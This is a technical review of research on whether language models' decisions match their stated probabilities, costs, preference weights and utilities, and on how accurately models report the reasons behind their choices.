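
In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) had seven models bet on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model first gave a probability in a separate conversation, then saw a market price and had to bet some of its $100. A model that believes an event has a probability of 0.6 should bet on "yes" if the price implies 0.45. Each model bet on the side its stated belief favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their stated beliefs more than half the time. Six of the seven models chose the right side in a practice market on a coin toss, so they could do the arithmetic.

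Seeing the market price may have changed the models' beliefs, but adjusting a belief towards the price wouldn't reverse a bet. A belief of 0.6 that moves towards a price of 0.45 is still above it. But a new estimate could fall on the other side, and in the betting prompt the models were told to "form your own estimate" before comparing it with the market. Many bets may therefore follow from a second belief that the researchers didn't compare with the bet. The bets were quite stable when Pal and colleagues changed the utility function the models had to maximise, with a correlation of about 90% between the sides the models chose. This could reflect a stable second belief or a stable bias. The sample prompt includes only one worked example, a bet on "yes", which might have encouraged such a bias.

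Pal and colleagues also ran two experiments without numerical costs. In one, models could search for the answer to a trivia question if they were unsure. In the other, a user told them their answer was wrong. Since there was no correct confidence threshold, the researchers checked only whether the models searched less often and stood by their answers more often as their confidence rose. In general they did, though often weakly. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, GPT-4o scored 0.84 for standing by its confident answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. The correlation between calibration and consistent action averaged only 0.17 across the experiments.

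*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reaches a more favourable conclusion. The researchers offered each model a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for correct code and charged $1 for incorrect code. They chose tasks so that each model could complete about half. For each contract, the model gave its chance of success and then, on the same line, accepted or declined. All the models were overconfident, but the researchers describe the models' decisions as approximately rational given those estimates.

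This conclusion rests on two checks, and both are easier to pass than they sound. In the first, the researchers grouped the contracts by how much money the model had made so far, and for each group found the threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds predicted nearly all of the decisions, but a threshold is more likely to predict decisions it was fitted to. If a model accepts 90% of contracts regardless of difficulty, a threshold of zero will predict 90% of its decisions.

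The second check was whether the models' utility rose with wealth. A model with wealth $w$ and threshold $t$ should be indifferent to a contract when its chance of success is exactly $t$, so

$$t\,[u(w+1)-u(w)]=(1-t)\,[u(w)-u(w-1)]$$

The researchers used this equation to calculate the utilities one dollar at a time, starting from a positive difference in utility between $0 and $1. If every threshold lies strictly between 0 and 1, every later difference is also positive, so the calculated utility rises with wealth for any model, rational or not. The evidence that the stated chances of success were related to the decisions is therefore the predictable threshold rather than the rising utility.

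### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the threshold was set. Wang and colleagues derived it from the penalties in the prompt, while the contract experiment allowed each model its own attitude to risk. But the contracts also had explicit payoffs, and the prompt told the models to maximise profit. To do that, they should have accepted any contract with a chance of success above 50%, but all of them were risk-averse. A model with a threshold of 70%, for instance, treats losing a dollar as 2.3 times as important as gaining one. The prompt may have encouraged this by also telling the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about.

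The caution was sometimes useful. After several failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the contracts, a much larger drop than in its stated chances of success, and its profits rose. Given the payoffs, declining a contract with a 60% stated chance of success contradicts that estimate, but the same decision counts as rational under a fitted threshold of 0.7.

The position of the stated probability also matters. In the contract experiment, the model stated its chance of success immediately before deciding, so the number could influence the decision. Pal and colleagues obtained their probabilities in a separate conversation. Wang and colleagues asked for the answer and the confidence in one response, but their prompt mentions the answer first. If a model followed that order, it stated its confidence too late to affect whether it answered. The best and worst results therefore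 fit the idea that models act more consistently on a number they have already written.

A further experiment by Pal and colleagues gives this idea limited support. They asked three open models to state their confidence at the end of an answer, before the user challenged it. Consistency rose by 0.19 when the researchers measured confidence by asking the question repeatedly and counting matching answers, but by only 0.01 when they used the probabilities of the model's first output token. The effect therefore depends heavily on how confidence is measured.

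Model generation explains less of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues and the contract experiment both included older models and models from the GPT-5 family, but reached different conclusions. Newer models also don't always abstain more readily. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 recent models on 15,000 questions, half of which were unanswerable because of missing information or a false premise. With a hint that refusing was allowed, GPT-5 refused 80% of the unanswerable questions, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol refused 62%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 92%.

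These figures show that many models can abstain often, so the near-total failure on the exam questions isn't universal. But detecting that a question has no answer is a different task from comparing a confidence of 0.8 with a threshold of 0.91. Lei and colleagues didn't compare the decisions with stated confidence, so their results can't show whether the decisions followed from it.

Reasoning has opposite effects in different tasks. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had models predict, for example, whether a lender would approve a loan, and then either act on the prediction or pass the decision to a person. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple prediction rule for similar cases. If a wrong action costs four times as much as passing the decision to a person, acting is worthwhile only when the accuracy is above 75%. They varied whether the prompt stated this cost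 ratio and whether the model reasoned at length.

| Correct decisions at a cost ratio of 4 | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The scores without stated costs don't show that the models made mistakes, since the models had no way to know the cost ratio. The useful comparison is between the two rows with stated costs, where more reasoning improved Qwen's decisions by 15 percentage points and GPT-5-mini's by 11. GPT-5.5 also improved with reasoning when it had the probability and the costs in its context.

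In Lei and colleagues' study, by contrast, reasoning made all four models answer more questions, including ones they should have refused. MiMo V2.5, an open model, refused 82% of unanswerable questions without reasoning and 58% with it, and its overall score also fell. GPT-5.6 Luna refused less often too, but its score rose because it answered many more of the answerable questions correctly. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares reasoning models with versions of the same models that lack reasoning training. The reasoning versions had a larger gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained, which the researchers attribute to the training.

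A plausible explanation is that reasoning helps with whatever the model treats as its task. A model choosing between two actions with known costs works through the costs, while a model given a difficult exam question works on the question and may come to treat abstaining as giving up. This would explain why DeepSeek-V3.2 matched its stated confidence even less often with reasoning (12%) than without it (18%). None of these experiments tests the explanation directly. A direct test would have to give the same model the same questions and vary only how prominently the prompt presents the choice to abstain.

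The models might also dislike abstaining even though the scoring rule makes it free. Lei and colleagues give a formula for a case like this. If refusing costs $C$, the threshold for answering falls to

$$\frac{\lambda - C}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, treating a refusal as a loss of 2 points would lower the confidence threshold for answering from 0.91 to 0.73. This could account for many of the answers that Wang and colleagues counted as contradictions. It explains answers at the highest penalty less well. To justify answering with a confidence of 0.5 when a mistake loses 100 points, a model would have to treat refusing as a loss of at least 49.5 points. More likely, the model gave the penalty too little weight or never compared it with its confidence. Researchers can also ask models what losses they assumed, but those answers need testing too.

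The costs can change the stated probability as well as the decision. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* separates these effects. The researchers first asked small models for the probability of an event, without mentioning a decision. In a new conversation, they gave the same evidence with the costs of each mistake, in one of eight wordings, and asked for a probability and an action. A change between the two probabilities suggests that the decision problem affected the belief. An action that contradicts the second probability shows that the model misapplied the costs.

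Because answers vary by chance, the researchers averaged five answers to the first question and estimated the difference to expect from chance alone. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected difference is about 0.09, so only larger average changes suggest that the costs affected the belief. The untrained models, from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, changed their probabilities when the costs appeared and also acted against the probabilities they had just stated. Training on examples that kept the original probability and applied the costs correctly substantially reduced both problems, including on subjects and wordings absent from the training examples.

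## Whether models can report the costs and weights behind their choices

A model that answers a question despite a heavy penalty for mistakes may have ignored the penalty, or it may treat abstaining as costly. A user can ask the model which costs it applied, but the answer explains the decision only if it matches how the model chooses. To check this, researchers estimate the costs that best account for the model's choices, called revealed costs, and compare them with the costs the model states.

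### Estimating costs from choices

Since one choice fits many combinations of belief and cost, researchers have to fix the probability before they can infer anything about the costs.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin and colleagues use the probability that the model states in a separate conversation. They then fit a discrete-choice model, a standard tool in economics for inferring preferences from many choices. It uses the softmax formula, the one that gave the near-rational agent's chance of treating a patient. For two actions, in terms of costs, it becomes

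$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{treat})}{\Pr(\text{withhold})}=\frac{p\,c_{FN}-(1-p)\,c_{FP}}{\beta}$$

The numerator is the expected cost of withholding treatment minus the expected cost of treating. $\beta$ measures how random the choices are.

Suppose a model treats half of the patients to whom it gives a probability of 0.2, and 73% of those to whom it gives 0.4. The left-hand side is then 0 for the first group and 1 for the second. If $\beta$ is 1, we have two equations:

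$$0.2\,c_{FN}-0.8\,c_{FP}=0 \qquad 0.4\,c_{FN}-0.6\,c_{FP}=1$$

The solution is a cost of 1 for a false alarm and 4 for a missed case. Real data include many groups, and no costs fit them all exactly, so the researchers choose the costs that make the observed choices most likely.

Costs of 10 and 40 with a $\beta$ of 10 would predict exactly the same choices. No amount of data can distinguish larger costs from less random choices, so the researchers set $\beta$ to 1 and interpret only the ratio of the costs, which is 4 in both cases.

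The ratio's accuracy depends on how closely the stated probabilities match the ones the model acts on. If this model had stated half of every probability it acted on, the same choices would have given a ratio of 9. Random errors change the ratio much less. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the stated probabilities, the estimated ratios typically changed by no more than 2.5%. But that check can't detect a consistent bias such as halving.

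The weights behind a model's choices are easier to estimate when the prompt contains everything that matters and the model doesn't have to judge an uncertain state. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) reports on Gemini 2.0's scores for randomised candidate profiles. A weighted sum of the candidates' attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores, so the researchers could estimate the weights without asking the model for a probability.

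### Comparing stated and revealed costs

Yamin and colleagues used the four medical tasks and four models from their earlier study. A model could again diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Deferring has the same cost whether or not the patient is ill. With costs of 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for deferring, the best policy is to rule out the condition when its probability is below 0.125, diagnose it above 0.5 and defer in between.

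The researchers asked each model for the three costs, first for the task in general and then for particular patients. They worked out which action followed from those costs and the model's stated probability, and counted how often the model had taken it. They did the same with the revealed costs.

| Decisions matched by | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
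| Costs stated for the task | 24.2% | 58.0% | 41.2% | 54.8% |
| Costs stated for the patient | 28.0% | 57.9% | 32.4% | 60.4% |
| Revealed costs | 82.2% | 74.6% | 73.1% | 61.3% |

The models' stated cost of a missed case was often higher than their decisions implied. The researchers conclude that stated costs do not reliably describe how the models decide.

The comparison favours the revealed costs, however. The researchers estimated those costs from the same decisions they then tried to match, and the paper describes no held-out cases. Overfitting probably explains little of the gap, because the researchers fitted only three costs for each model and task. A greater advantage is that the revealed costs already reflect how often the model deferred, while the stated costs don't.

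Some models deferred almost every time in some settings. A deferral cost near zero then matches nearly every decision, however little the model's choices depend on the patient. With the other costs at 1 and 4, a deferral cost above 0.8 would match none of those deferrals, because deferring would never be the best action. A misstated deferral cost can therefore make the score very low even if the model correctly states the cost of a missed case relative to a false alarm. This may have happened with GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) on diabetes, where the stated costs matched 0% of decisions and the revealed costs matched 98.6%.

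Without the diabetes task, the results differ sharply between models. The costs that GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) stated for each task still matched only 32% of its decisions, while its revealed costs matched 77%. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the figures were 64% and 73%. Llama's stated costs matched slightly more decisions than its revealed costs, 59% against 57%. In four of the 16 combinations of model and task, the costs stated for the patient matched more decisions than the revealed costs did. This can happen because the fitting procedure maximises the likelihood of the choices rather than the number of matches.

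The wording of the questions is a more basic problem. The paper describes asking models which cost ratios they are using, but the prompts in its appendix are about what the costs "should be" in a system that supports clinical decisions. A doctor might sincerely say that a missed case should count ten times as much as a false alarm, yet act as if it counted three times as much. That answer would be a poor guide to the doctor's decisions, but it wouldn't be a false report about them, because it only described what the costs should be.

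The prompts also differ in how they describe deferral. Those asking for costs define it as postponing the diagnosis for further testing, but in the decisions, as in the earlier study, it means only that the model said it couldn't decide. A model might say so because the evidence is inconclusive, without comparing the cost of a test with the cost of a mistake.

### A comparison on held-out choices

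Freedman and Toni avoid several of these problems. The models they tested chose between two options, such as two drugs, each described by four attributes at a low, medium or high level. In the same response, the model named the attribute that mattered most to its choice. The researchers estimated each attribute's weight from 400 of these choices and tested the weights on 100 others.

An attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight times the difference between the options on that attribute. For example, suppose efficacy has a weight of 2 and safety 1.5. If one drug is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 2 and safety 3. Safety is then the main reason for that choice, even though efficacy has the larger weight.

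Across four model families, each with and without extended reasoning, the estimated weights predicted 80.4% of the choices on the new problems. The models named the attribute with the largest estimated contribution 61.0% of the time. Many of the mismatches occurred when the two largest contributions were close. The mismatch rate was 42% when these contributions were most similar and 11% when they were furthest apart.

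The researchers then looked at 314 cases where the attribute the model named wasn't the one with the largest estimated contribution. They removed one of the two attributes from the prompt and asked again. Removing the attribute with the largest estimated contribution changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the one the model had named. Some choices would have changed anyway, because the models didn't always choose the same option when the researchers repeated or reordered a problem, but that alone wouldn't explain the difference between the two rates.

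This is better evidence than a match rate because it doesn't depend on the estimated weights being correct. It suggests that models' stated reasons are often right when one reason clearly dominates, and that when the stated and estimated reasons differ, the estimated one is usually more accurate. However, the problems were artificial, and the removal test covered only three combinations of model and subject.

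### Changing the costs through the prompt

If revealed costs describe a stable preference, they should stay the same when a model gets better information. Yamin and colleagues tested this by putting the model's own stated probability into the decision prompt. Newly estimated costs then matched 85% to 100% of decisions, with Llama the lowest and GPT-5 with high reasoning the highest.

Part of this improvement probably came from removing the differences between conversations. Sun and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5.5 applied stated costs almost perfectly when its own probability was visible to it. But the revealed costs also changed. The models deferred less, as though the cost of deferring had risen relative to that of a wrong diagnosis. An explanation based on how a model decides without seeing its probability would therefore misdescribe its decisions when the probability is visible.

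The researchers also told the models which costs to use, then estimated the revealed costs again. They measured progress on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of a ratio counts equally. If a model starts with a ratio of 2 and the prompt asks for 8, reaching 4 is halfway.

The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to end up near the target (80% to 120% of the way there), although its ratios moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings. With minimal reasoning, its ratios moved in the wrong direction in 25% of settings and often stopped short of the target. Llama's ratios were the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek's were the most likely to move in the wrong direction. The ratio of missed cases to false alarms moved in the wrong direction more often than the cost of deferring did.

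The researchers also tested whether revealed costs could predict how much an instruction would help. For each instruction, they calculated how much the loss would fall if the model kept its stated probabilities and fully adopted the new costs. The correlation between this prediction and the actual reduction was 0.56. It rose to 0.91 when they instead used the costs estimated from the model's decisions after the instruction.

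Only the first of these is a true prediction, because the second uses the same decisions whose loss it is meant to predict. The higher correlation still supports the narrower conclusion that a change in costs, with the stated probabilities held fixed, accounts for most of the differences in how much the instructions helped.

The effect of correcting the models' probabilities was harder to predict. The researchers put the true probabilities into the prompt and predicted the benefit by assuming that the revealed costs would stay the same. The correlation with the actual benefit was −0.26, so larger predicted gains tended to go with slightly smaller actual ones. When they let the costs change too, again using decisions made after the intervention, the correlation was 0.75.

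### Reporting weights learned from examples

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, reach a more favourable conclusion about self-reports. They taught two old OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat or Thor buying a refrigerator. Each character cared about five attributes of the options, with random weights between −100 and 100.

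The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) the models on 50 choices by each character. The examples did not include the weights. Macbeth might prefer small flats with low ceilings, so a model could not infer his weights from common sense about what buyers want.

The researchers then used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights the models were using. The estimates correlated with the random weights at 0.84 and 0.87, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the researchers showed the models two options and asked how heavily they had weighted each attribute, without letting them state a choice, so the models couldn't work out the weights by looking back at their choices.

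| Correlation between reported weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights, reported by the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Learned weights, reported by the fine-tuned models | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Learned weights, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native weights, before training on accurate reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native weights, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

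A correlation of 0.5 means the reports accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the weights, and one of 0.75 means they accounted for over half. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation researchers have found in people is about 0.8.

For the third row, the researchers trained the models on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested their reports for the other half, then swapped the halves. The improvement therefore couldn't come from memorising the answers.

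The last two rows are from an experiment on native preferences, which a model has without being taught them. The researchers added 100 new characters with new kinds of choices, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. They estimated each character's weights from 100 choices and compared those weights with the ones the model reported. Training on reports about the original characters also improved the reports about the new ones.

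This result is the most relevant to ordinary use, where nobody has taught the model random weights. But it is also easier to explain without self-knowledge. A model that uses common sense to decide which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer can use the same common sense to guess the weights. The first experiment ruled this out by using random weights, but this result has no comparable control.

The training may also have taught the models how to use the scale. The models report weights from −100 to 100, but the prompt doesn't define negative weights. A model might give price a weight of 80 because price matters a lot, while the researchers would record a preference for low prices as −80. Examples of correct reports would teach the model to use the minus sign, which would raise the correlation even if the model had learned nothing new about its choices. Giving the untrained models an explanation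 of the scale would show how much of the improvement came from learning the scale.

### Replications in open models

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the first experiment with Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). All of them learned to choose well, but only the largest began to report the learned weights accurately. In the 4 and 8 billion parameter models, reported and actual weights were negatively correlated, which the researchers can't fully explain.

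Even in the largest model, accurate reports came much later than good choices. The researchers adjusted the training settings and tested the model at two points.

| Correlation | After 1,000 training steps | After 3,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in use with the correct weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Reported weights with the weights in use | 0.25 | 0.83 |

After 1,000 steps, the model made competent choices, and someone who checked only those choices might have trusted its account of how it decided. The researchers suggest that reports become accurate once the model stores its preferences where its existing mechanisms for describing things can use them, and they support this with experiments on the model's internal activity.

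When the model could reason before answering, the delay was much less noticeable and its reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training. This may be because it could consider example choices in its reasoning and infer the weights from them, which Plunkett and colleagues had prevented by asking for the weights alone.

The researchers also trained two sizes of Google's Gemma 4 with 15 combinations of settings. Only some runs of the larger, 31-billion-parameter model produced both good choices and accurate reports. In the other runs with good choices, the correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.3 or lower. Accurate reporting depends on training settings as well as model size, so results for one model are weak evidence about another.

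### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

The studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. Plunkett and colleagues' correlations of 0.7 and above come from models they trained to give accurate reports. The medical models had no such training, and neither had the GPT-4o models when their reports of native weights reached correlations of 0.46 and 0.40. Those correlations are moderate, and common sense may account for much of them.

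The two measures also differ in which errors they detect. Adding the same amount to every weight doesn't affect a correlation, but it can change decisions. Suppose a model gives ceiling height a weight of 40 and floor area −40, but reports every weight as 30 higher, so these become 70 and −10. The correlation is still perfect. Suppose also that one flat beats an otherwise identical one by 0.3 on ceiling height and is larger by 0.5 on floor area, both as fractions of the attribute's range. With the real weights, its advantage is 40 × 0.3 − 40 × 0.5 = −8, so the model rejects it. With the reported weights, its advantage is 70 × 0.3 − 10 × 0.5 = 16, so a reader would expect the model to choose it.

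Yamin and colleagues' test required the stated costs to predict the exact action, so a mistake about the cost of deferring could make almost every decision count as a mismatch. The test also depended on the stated probabilities being right, whereas Plunkett and colleagues gave the flats' attributes in the prompt. Yamin and colleagues asked what the costs should be, while Plunkett and colleagues asked how heavily the model had weighted each attribute.

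A more decisive experiment would combine the two designs. Researchers could train models on medical decisions generated from random cost ratios, ask each model which ratio it used, and test the answer on new patients. They could then apply both measures to the same reports to see how much of the disagreement remains.

### Whether accurate reports need privileged access

Even an accurate report might not come from the process that produced the decision. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) call Plunkett and colleagues' work the most carefully controlled positive result in this field, but they don't think it establishes introspection in a strong sense.

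They first ask whether a model has privileged access, meaning information about its own workings that an outsider lacks. An outsider who saw only the prompt couldn't know Macbeth's random weights, but one who could ask the model to make many choices could estimate them, which is how the researchers measured them.

They also ask whether the model's report comes from monitoring its decision process. Fine-tuning might instead have stored a separate fact, such as that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, which the model retrieves when someone asks about his weights. Plunkett and colleagues accept this possibility and say that they didn't test for introspection.

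A stored fact is just as useful to a user who only wants to know Macbeth's weights, as long as it is correct. But the report would become wrong if further training changed the choices and left the fact unchanged. Choices and reports can differ in this way, as they did in the Qwen model after 1,000 steps.

One test for privileged access is whether a model explains itself better than another model can. *Would this change your answer?* found no such advantage, while *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found an advantage even over stronger models. Some of that advantage could come from access to hidden reasoning, but Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, also showed it.

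*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also reports that models trained to explain themselves did better than other models trained to explain them, even when the other models were more capable. One of its tests was about what happens when part of the input is removed, so the kind of question doesn't fully explain why the results conflict. Singh and colleagues reply that the advantage follows from the architecture, because a model already uses its own internal representations, while another model has to learn to translate them.

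Training a model on correct reports can make its reports more accurate without making them depend on what they describe. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found this effect with ordinary fine-tuning and addressed it by altering the model's internal signals during training, so that a correct report had to change with them. Plunkett and colleagues trained on correct weights without altering those signals, so their higher correlations don't show that the reports came to depend more on the decision process.

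Training also seems to work better for narrow questions than for open explanations. *Would this change your answer?* trained models to predict whether a change to the prompt would change their behaviour. The models improved on new cases, including a kind of test they had not been trained on, and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did when it read the same transcripts.

When the researchers instead trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words, a very large Qwen model became better at recognising when a hint in the prompt had influenced it (accuracy rose from 59% to 68%), but the 8-billion-parameter model didn't improve. The researchers then gave the trained models' explanations to other models, which had to predict the effects of changes to the prompt. The explanations helped weak predictors, but they often contained confident, specific claims that were wrong, and these misled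 strong predictors.

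## Whether utility scores fit together and match behaviour

The medical diagnoses in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* depended on only three costs, but a model that helps people choose flights or apartments has to score many options. Its scores can contradict one another, and contradictory scores imply different choices, so they can't all explain the same one.

### What coherence requires

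No set of scores can represent preferences that form a cycle. If a model prefers a plane to a train, a train to a bus and a bus to a plane, the plane's score would have to be both higher and lower than the bus's.

Scores in dollars also have to add up. Suppose a model answers that a traveller would pay at most $300 for flight A and at most $220 for flight B. The traveller should then be indifferent between the flights when B costs $80 less than A. If the model answers $40 when asked directly how much cheaper B would have to be, it contradicts its first two answers. Comparisons through a third flight must add up too. If A is worth $50 more than flight C, and C is worth $30 more than B, then A must be worth $80 more than B.

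A contradiction like this can change the decision. If A costs $60 more than B, the separate prices imply that the traveller should buy A, while the direct comparison implies that they should buy B.

Finally, the scores should stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Scores can be fully consistent with one another within one wording and still fail this condition, because each wording may produce a different consistent set.

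### Prices for flights, apartments and hotels

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one utility function could reproduce models' answers about what a person would pay. The models read a short description of someone's preferences, such as those of a traveller who mainly wants a low fare. Some questions asked for the most this person would pay for one item. Others gave two offers with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between the offers.

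The researchers asked each of six models 300 such questions, 15 times each and always in a new conversation. They averaged the answers to each question to cancel out most of the random variation. For each description, they then searched for the dollar values that best reproduced these averages. In the flight example, where the answers are 300, 220 and 40, the best values are about $287 for A and $233 for B. These values miss each answer by about $13, and the researchers used this typical miss as their main measure. They let each item have any value, so a model couldn't fail merely because of a wrong assumption about, say, how travel time affects the value of a flight.

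Five models failed the test for all nine descriptions, and Qwen 3.6 failed it for four. The table gives the typical miss as a percentage of the offers' average price. The last two columns show how often, across 48 pairs of offers, the separate prices and the direct comparison clearly disagreed, and how often they clearly favoured opposite offers.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Clear disagreement | Opposite choice |
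|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Qwen had the fewest clear disagreements but the largest miss on hotels. Its low count isn't good evidence of coherence, because its answers probably varied more from one attempt to the next, which makes a disagreement harder to establish.

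For flights and apartments the typical miss is small and would rarely matter when one offer is much better than another. But Claude Opus 4.8's separate prices and direct comparisons favoured opposite flights in 5 of 18 pairs. In those pairs, a booking program's recommendation would depend on which kind of answer it used, and it could show the customer a correct calculation either way.

The hotel figures look much worse, partly because of the design. There were only three rooms, offered at $100, $550 or $1,000 a night, so three values had to account for 23 answers, compared with 19 values for 38 answers about flights. The test also assumes that every dollar matters equally, however much the person has already spent. Someone with a firm limit of $250 a night might give that as the most they would pay for both a good room and a superb one, and still prefer the superb room when both are cheap.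 That person would fail the test without being irrational. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out firm budgets, though none of their hotel descriptions mentions one.

Chains of comparisons were more consistent. The sum of two steps clearly differed from the direct answer in 6% to 69% of cases, depending on the model, but the two almost never favoured opposite offers. Longer chains were less consistent when the researchers divided four changes in a single feature, such as travel time, into smaller steps. GPT-OSS's sum differed from its direct answer by an average of 8% of the price with two steps and 36% with 16. For GPT-5.5, the gap grew from 6% to 12%. This may be because small errors in the same direction add up. If a model answers $10 for every step that is really worth $7, 16 steps overstate the total by $48.

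Ford and colleagues didn't put the same questions to people, who also contradict themselves about prices. Asking them would show whether the models are less consistent than the customers they stand in for. But even if people were just as inconsistent, a model's contradictory prices would not explain its decisions any better.

### Utilities fitted to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reached a far more favourable conclusion in *Utility Engineering* by asking models for choices instead of numbers. They wrote 500 outcomes, including "You receive a kayak" and an asteroid striking the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options.

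They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model in DeLLMa. It treats the utility of an outcome $x$ as varying around an average $\mu_x$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$, and predicts that

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time.

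The fitted utilities predicted choices better in larger models, which also had fewer cycles. Random choices would form a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, compared with less than 1% in the largest models. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

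Those models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, but newer ones show the same trend. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

*Utility Engineering* estimated how many lives in one country GPT-4o would trade for a life in another, and reported a rate of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. This is the paper's best-known result and its most disputed. Critics pointed out that the researchers had asked the model which of two observations about the world it would prefer, rather than asking it to make a trade. A model can read that as a question about which news is better. News that an American has survived malaria also implies that an American caught it, which is unusual and worrying, so a model could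 prefer to hear about a Nigerian survivor without valuing Nigerian lives more.

One critic reran the experiment with the released code and stated explicitly that the people in the other option would die. GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4. The order of the groups stayed the same. The paper's first author defended the method, replying that the new wording describes different states of the world, so the utilities should differ somewhat, and that the rates move much closer to one when the model reasons before answering. This second point means that the rates measured without reasoning don't describe how the same model would choose after reasoning.

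The rates are so fragile partly because they depend exponentially on differences in utility. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of saving $N$ people as $a\ln N+b$. If $a$ is the same for two groups, the exchange rate between them is $e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}$. A gap in $b$ of $1.8a$ gives a rate of about 6, while a gap of $0.7a$ gives a rate of about 2. A moderate change in the utilities can therefore make an extreme rate much milder without changing the ranking.

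The researchers checked that the utilities were stable across seven languages, several phrasings of the question, different labels for the options and long passages of unrelated computer code. The utilities from different versions were highly correlated, but a correlation could stay high even if all the gaps between utilities shrank. The phrasings also differed only slightly, for instance asking which option the model would "select" instead of "prefer".

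Another objection is that models often choose by position. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was option A. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, since the model consistently took the money when they raised the amount to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging over both orders also made the utilities better at predicting other choices. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) gives some support to this interpretation. Grok 3 was offered four meaningless labels in changing orders and chose the first one all 50 times. Models seem to choose by position when they have no other basis for choosing, so a single forced choice may not express a preference.

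### Why choices fit more easily than prices

A choice carries much less information than a price. In the flight example, the separate prices and the direct comparison both imply that A is better than B, but they imply different dollar amounts for how much better. Someone who recorded only the preferred flight would miss this contradiction. Ford and colleagues make the general point that a ranking without cycles doesn't guarantee coherent dollar amounts.

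The two studies also treat inconsistent choices differently. A Thurstonian model allows for variation in choices and gives each outcome its own variance, so it can treat many inconsistent answers as noise. Ford and colleagues averaged out the noise and tested what remained. The comparisons also differ in difficulty, since many pairs from a list that includes both kayaks and asteroid strikes are easy to rank, whereas two similar flights are not.

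The biggest difference may be that Mazeika and colleagues fitted their utilities to one kind of question, while the clearest failures in the pricing study came from comparing two kinds. When Ford and colleagues compared exchange payments only with other exchange payments, the contradictions were generally smaller and reversals were rare. Neither study asked the same model for both choices and prices for the same items, so nobody knows how much of the gap comes from asking for numbers and how much from mixing questions. The pricing study also concerned a described customer's preferences, while Mazeika and colleagues asked about the model's own.

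### Whether fitted utilities predict other behaviour

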